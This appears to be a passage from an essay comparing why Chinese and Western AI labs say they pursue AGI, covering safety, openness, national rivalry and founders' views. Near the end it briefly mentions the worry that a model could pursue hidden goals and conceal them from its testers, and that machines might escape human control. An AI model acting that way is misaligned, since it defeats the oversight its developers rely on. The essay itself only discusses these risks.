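| DeepSeek | "unraveling the mystery of AGI", in ChinaTalk | "make society more efficient", from Liang | – | "a contributor instead of freeriding", from Liang | "we can do both", from Liang | "accessible and affordable to everyone", from Liang |
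| Zhipu | Finding out what AGI ultimately is, from Zhang Peng | – | Safety governance, from Tang | Contributing to the nation, from Tang | Making each stage useful to industry, from Zhang Peng | "technical access without borders" |
| Moonshot | "I hope it has no end", from Yang | Raising the upper bound of civilisation, from Yang | – | A greater Chinese contribution to innovation, from Yang | AGI and products "both goals in themselves", in ChinaTalk | Making AI accessible to the world, from Yang |
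| MiniMax | – | "Intelligence with Everyone" | – | – | – | Open models until AGI, from Yan |
| Qwen | One agent that sees, hears, speaks and acts, from Lin | Helping all of humanity, from Lin | – | – | – | Small models for students, from Lin |

Benefit is the most widely shared reason, probably because it is the easiest to give. Every Western lab in the table cites safety, but Zhipu is the only one of the five Chinese labs that does, and it added safety in 2026. Four of the Chinese labs cite curiosity, compared with one Western lab, and all five talk about openness or access.

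OpenAI's dash under national advantage applies only to the statements of purpose discussed here. Like most American companies, it has also appealed to competition with China when lobbying in Washington. All eight labs sell something, so the commerce column would have more entries if it recorded what they do rather than their stated reasons.

### DeepSeek and the early OpenAI

Yu told Liang in 2024 that DeepSeek seemed idealistic in the way OpenAI had in its early days. The comparison is a good one, because both labs started with money from people who weren't asking for a quick return. OpenAI's donors committed $1 billion, and the lab expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. DeepSeek had money from Liang's hedge fund. Both labs encouraged researchers to publish and hoped that an ambitious goal would attract the best of them.

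Within three years of its founding, OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. DeepSeek is more than three years old and still releases its models. It has never said that publishing might be dangerous, so it has had one fewer reason to stop.

Amodei told ChinaTalk that companies that start with open weights often stop releasing them because they eventually have to make a profit. DeepSeek's planned stock-market listing will test this explanation.

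OpenAI was also something of a model for the Chinese founders. Yang hoped Moonshot would share its idealism. He praised OpenAI for committing to the right path by 2018 and thought much of its advantage came from that foresight. Liang was less reverent, telling Yu that "OpenAI is not a god" and would not necessarily always be in front. Neither showed much interest in the fears that OpenAI's founders had expressed in its first announcement.

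### Liang and Hassabis inside their companies

ChinaTalk's essay compares Liang with Hassabis because both decided that a research lab could pursue its mission inside a business. In Mallaby's account, Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, gave Hassabis a choice between spending the best years of his career gathering resources on Google's scale and using Google's straight away. Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google. He later complained that Google's leaders in California treated him as just another employee, and he no longer had the final say over what his lab produced.

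Liang has kept control of DeepSeek, but this has left the company severely short of chips. Hassabis solved the same problem by selling DeepMind to Google, and lost control of it as a result.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced his departure on the day Hassabis changed jobs, and is co-founding a company to automate scientific research. According to Nolan, Dean said that working outside a public company would leave his team free to make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interests. DeepSeek, by contrast, is moving towards a stock market listing. A listing needn't make it more like Google if Liang keeps most of the votes, because Hassabis's difficulty was that somebody else could overrule him.

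### National advantage on both sides

Amodei is unusual in having commented directly on DeepSeek's reasons. He wrote in January 2025 that its staff seemed like "smart, curious researchers who just want to make useful technology". He more or less accepted what Liang says about himself, but didn't think it mattered because DeepSeek is "beholden to an authoritarian government". The more a founder's government can take from him, the less we can predict from his motives how people will use his technology.

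Liang could reply that the US government can download any open weights that the Chinese government can. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a model also needs chips to run on, so a citizen with the weights on a flash drive couldn't resist a state with the biggest data centres. He is right about the citizen, but the argument is less convincing between countries, because the US has far more computing power than China and could make better use of a Chinese model than China can.

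He stressed that he objected to China's form of government, not to the Chinese people, and that he would think quite differently if China had become more liberal. He also worries about abuses at home, which would weaken the argument for a democratic lead. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he warns that governments could use drone armies that obey unlawful orders, or AI that infers the most private details of every citizen's life, and he wants democracies to strengthen their legal protections in advance.

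Liang wants China to contribute new methods, which it can do while America does too, whereas Amodei wants democracies to be ahead of China. Amodei told ChinaTalk that China should still share in the benefits, for example by paying for a model's help with a cancer drug through an API that blocks military requests, but Anthropic doesn't currently sell to China.

Amodei's argument also suits his company, since restrictions on Chinese labs limit some of Anthropic's competitors, though he denies that this is the purpose. We should be as cautious about inferring his motives from this benefit as we would be with Liang, whose patriotism about chips also protects his supply of them.

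### Does position in the race explain the difference?

One explanation is that a lab talks about danger when it is ahead and about catching up when it is behind. This would account for Tang's new interest in safety after GLM-5.2, and for the fact that only Americans argue for keeping a lead.

OpenAI and Anthropic talked about danger from the beginning, when they were also behind. OpenAI had no models when it warned in 2015 that human-level AI could damage society, and Google was well ahead of it. Anthropic's founders started behind OpenAI, the company they had left. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax mostly did not talk about danger at the same stage, so being behind is a poor explanation for the difference.

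A lab's competitive position better explains its openness. OpenAI promised to share its work when it was new and unknown, and became more closed as its models improved. This fits Yang's view in 2024 that only followers publish.

### What politics can explain

Amodei has published an essay about how governments, including America's, might use AI to become tyrannies. A Chinese founder can't publish one like it about his own government. He also can't easily argue that his lab should get to AGI first to keep it out of the wrong hands, because people would wonder whether he meant Beijing's. Chinese founders therefore have good reason to avoid the subject of who should hold power over AGI. Tang and Yan have handled it by saying that nobody should hold that power alone, which doesn't single out any government.

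Politics shapes what Americans say too. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he had long believed the US should stay ahead of China but was only now talking about it. But he had already called for stronger export controls a few weeks before his essay on DeepSeek, in which he argued that the lab's success hadn't weakened the case for them. He also said that companies had a point when they opposed safety laws by arguing that China would jump ahead. An American lab that wants regulation therefore has to explain what it would do about China.

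Still, politics doesn't explain why Chinese founders hardly ever say that their labs are more careful than American ones. Nothing in Chinese politics prevents a founder from saying this about OpenAI, officials would probably enjoy hearing it, and it might reassure foreign customers. Founders already say that their models are cheaper, more open or more efficient than American ones.

### Different ideas about what could go wrong

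The reasons probably differ mainly because the founders learned to think about AI among different people. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic spent time with people who had argued for years about machines that might escape human control. Many of them feared AI before they started building it, so they had to explain why they were building it anyway. Among the Chinese founders, Liang came to AGI from finance, Tang from studying networks of academic papers, and Yang from research on language models.

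When interviewers asked Yang about Anthropic's interpretability work in 2024, he said that interpretability was fundamentally about trust, and that a model that hardly ever hallucinated wouldn't need it because everything it said would be correct. Anthropic also wants interpretability because a model that knows all the right answers could still pursue its own goals and hide them from the people testing it.

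He also said that alignment follows a scaling law, so people can solve it if they find the right data. If he is right, aligning a model is ordinary engineering that any competent lab can do, and it doesn't much matter which lab gets to AGI first. Anthropic's argument makes sense only if alignment might be so hard that most labs would get it wrong. So the disagreement about who should build AGI comes largely from different views of how hard it is to make AGI safe.

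Both views are found in China and in the West. Yang earned his doctorate in America and worked at Google Brain and Meta AI, where many people shared his view, and some Chinese scientists worry about loss of control as much as anyone at Anthropic. Founders can also become concerned about a risk later. When Tang made safety a research goal in 2026, he chose mechanistic interpretability, one of the methods that Anthropic's researchers had been most excited about three years earlier.
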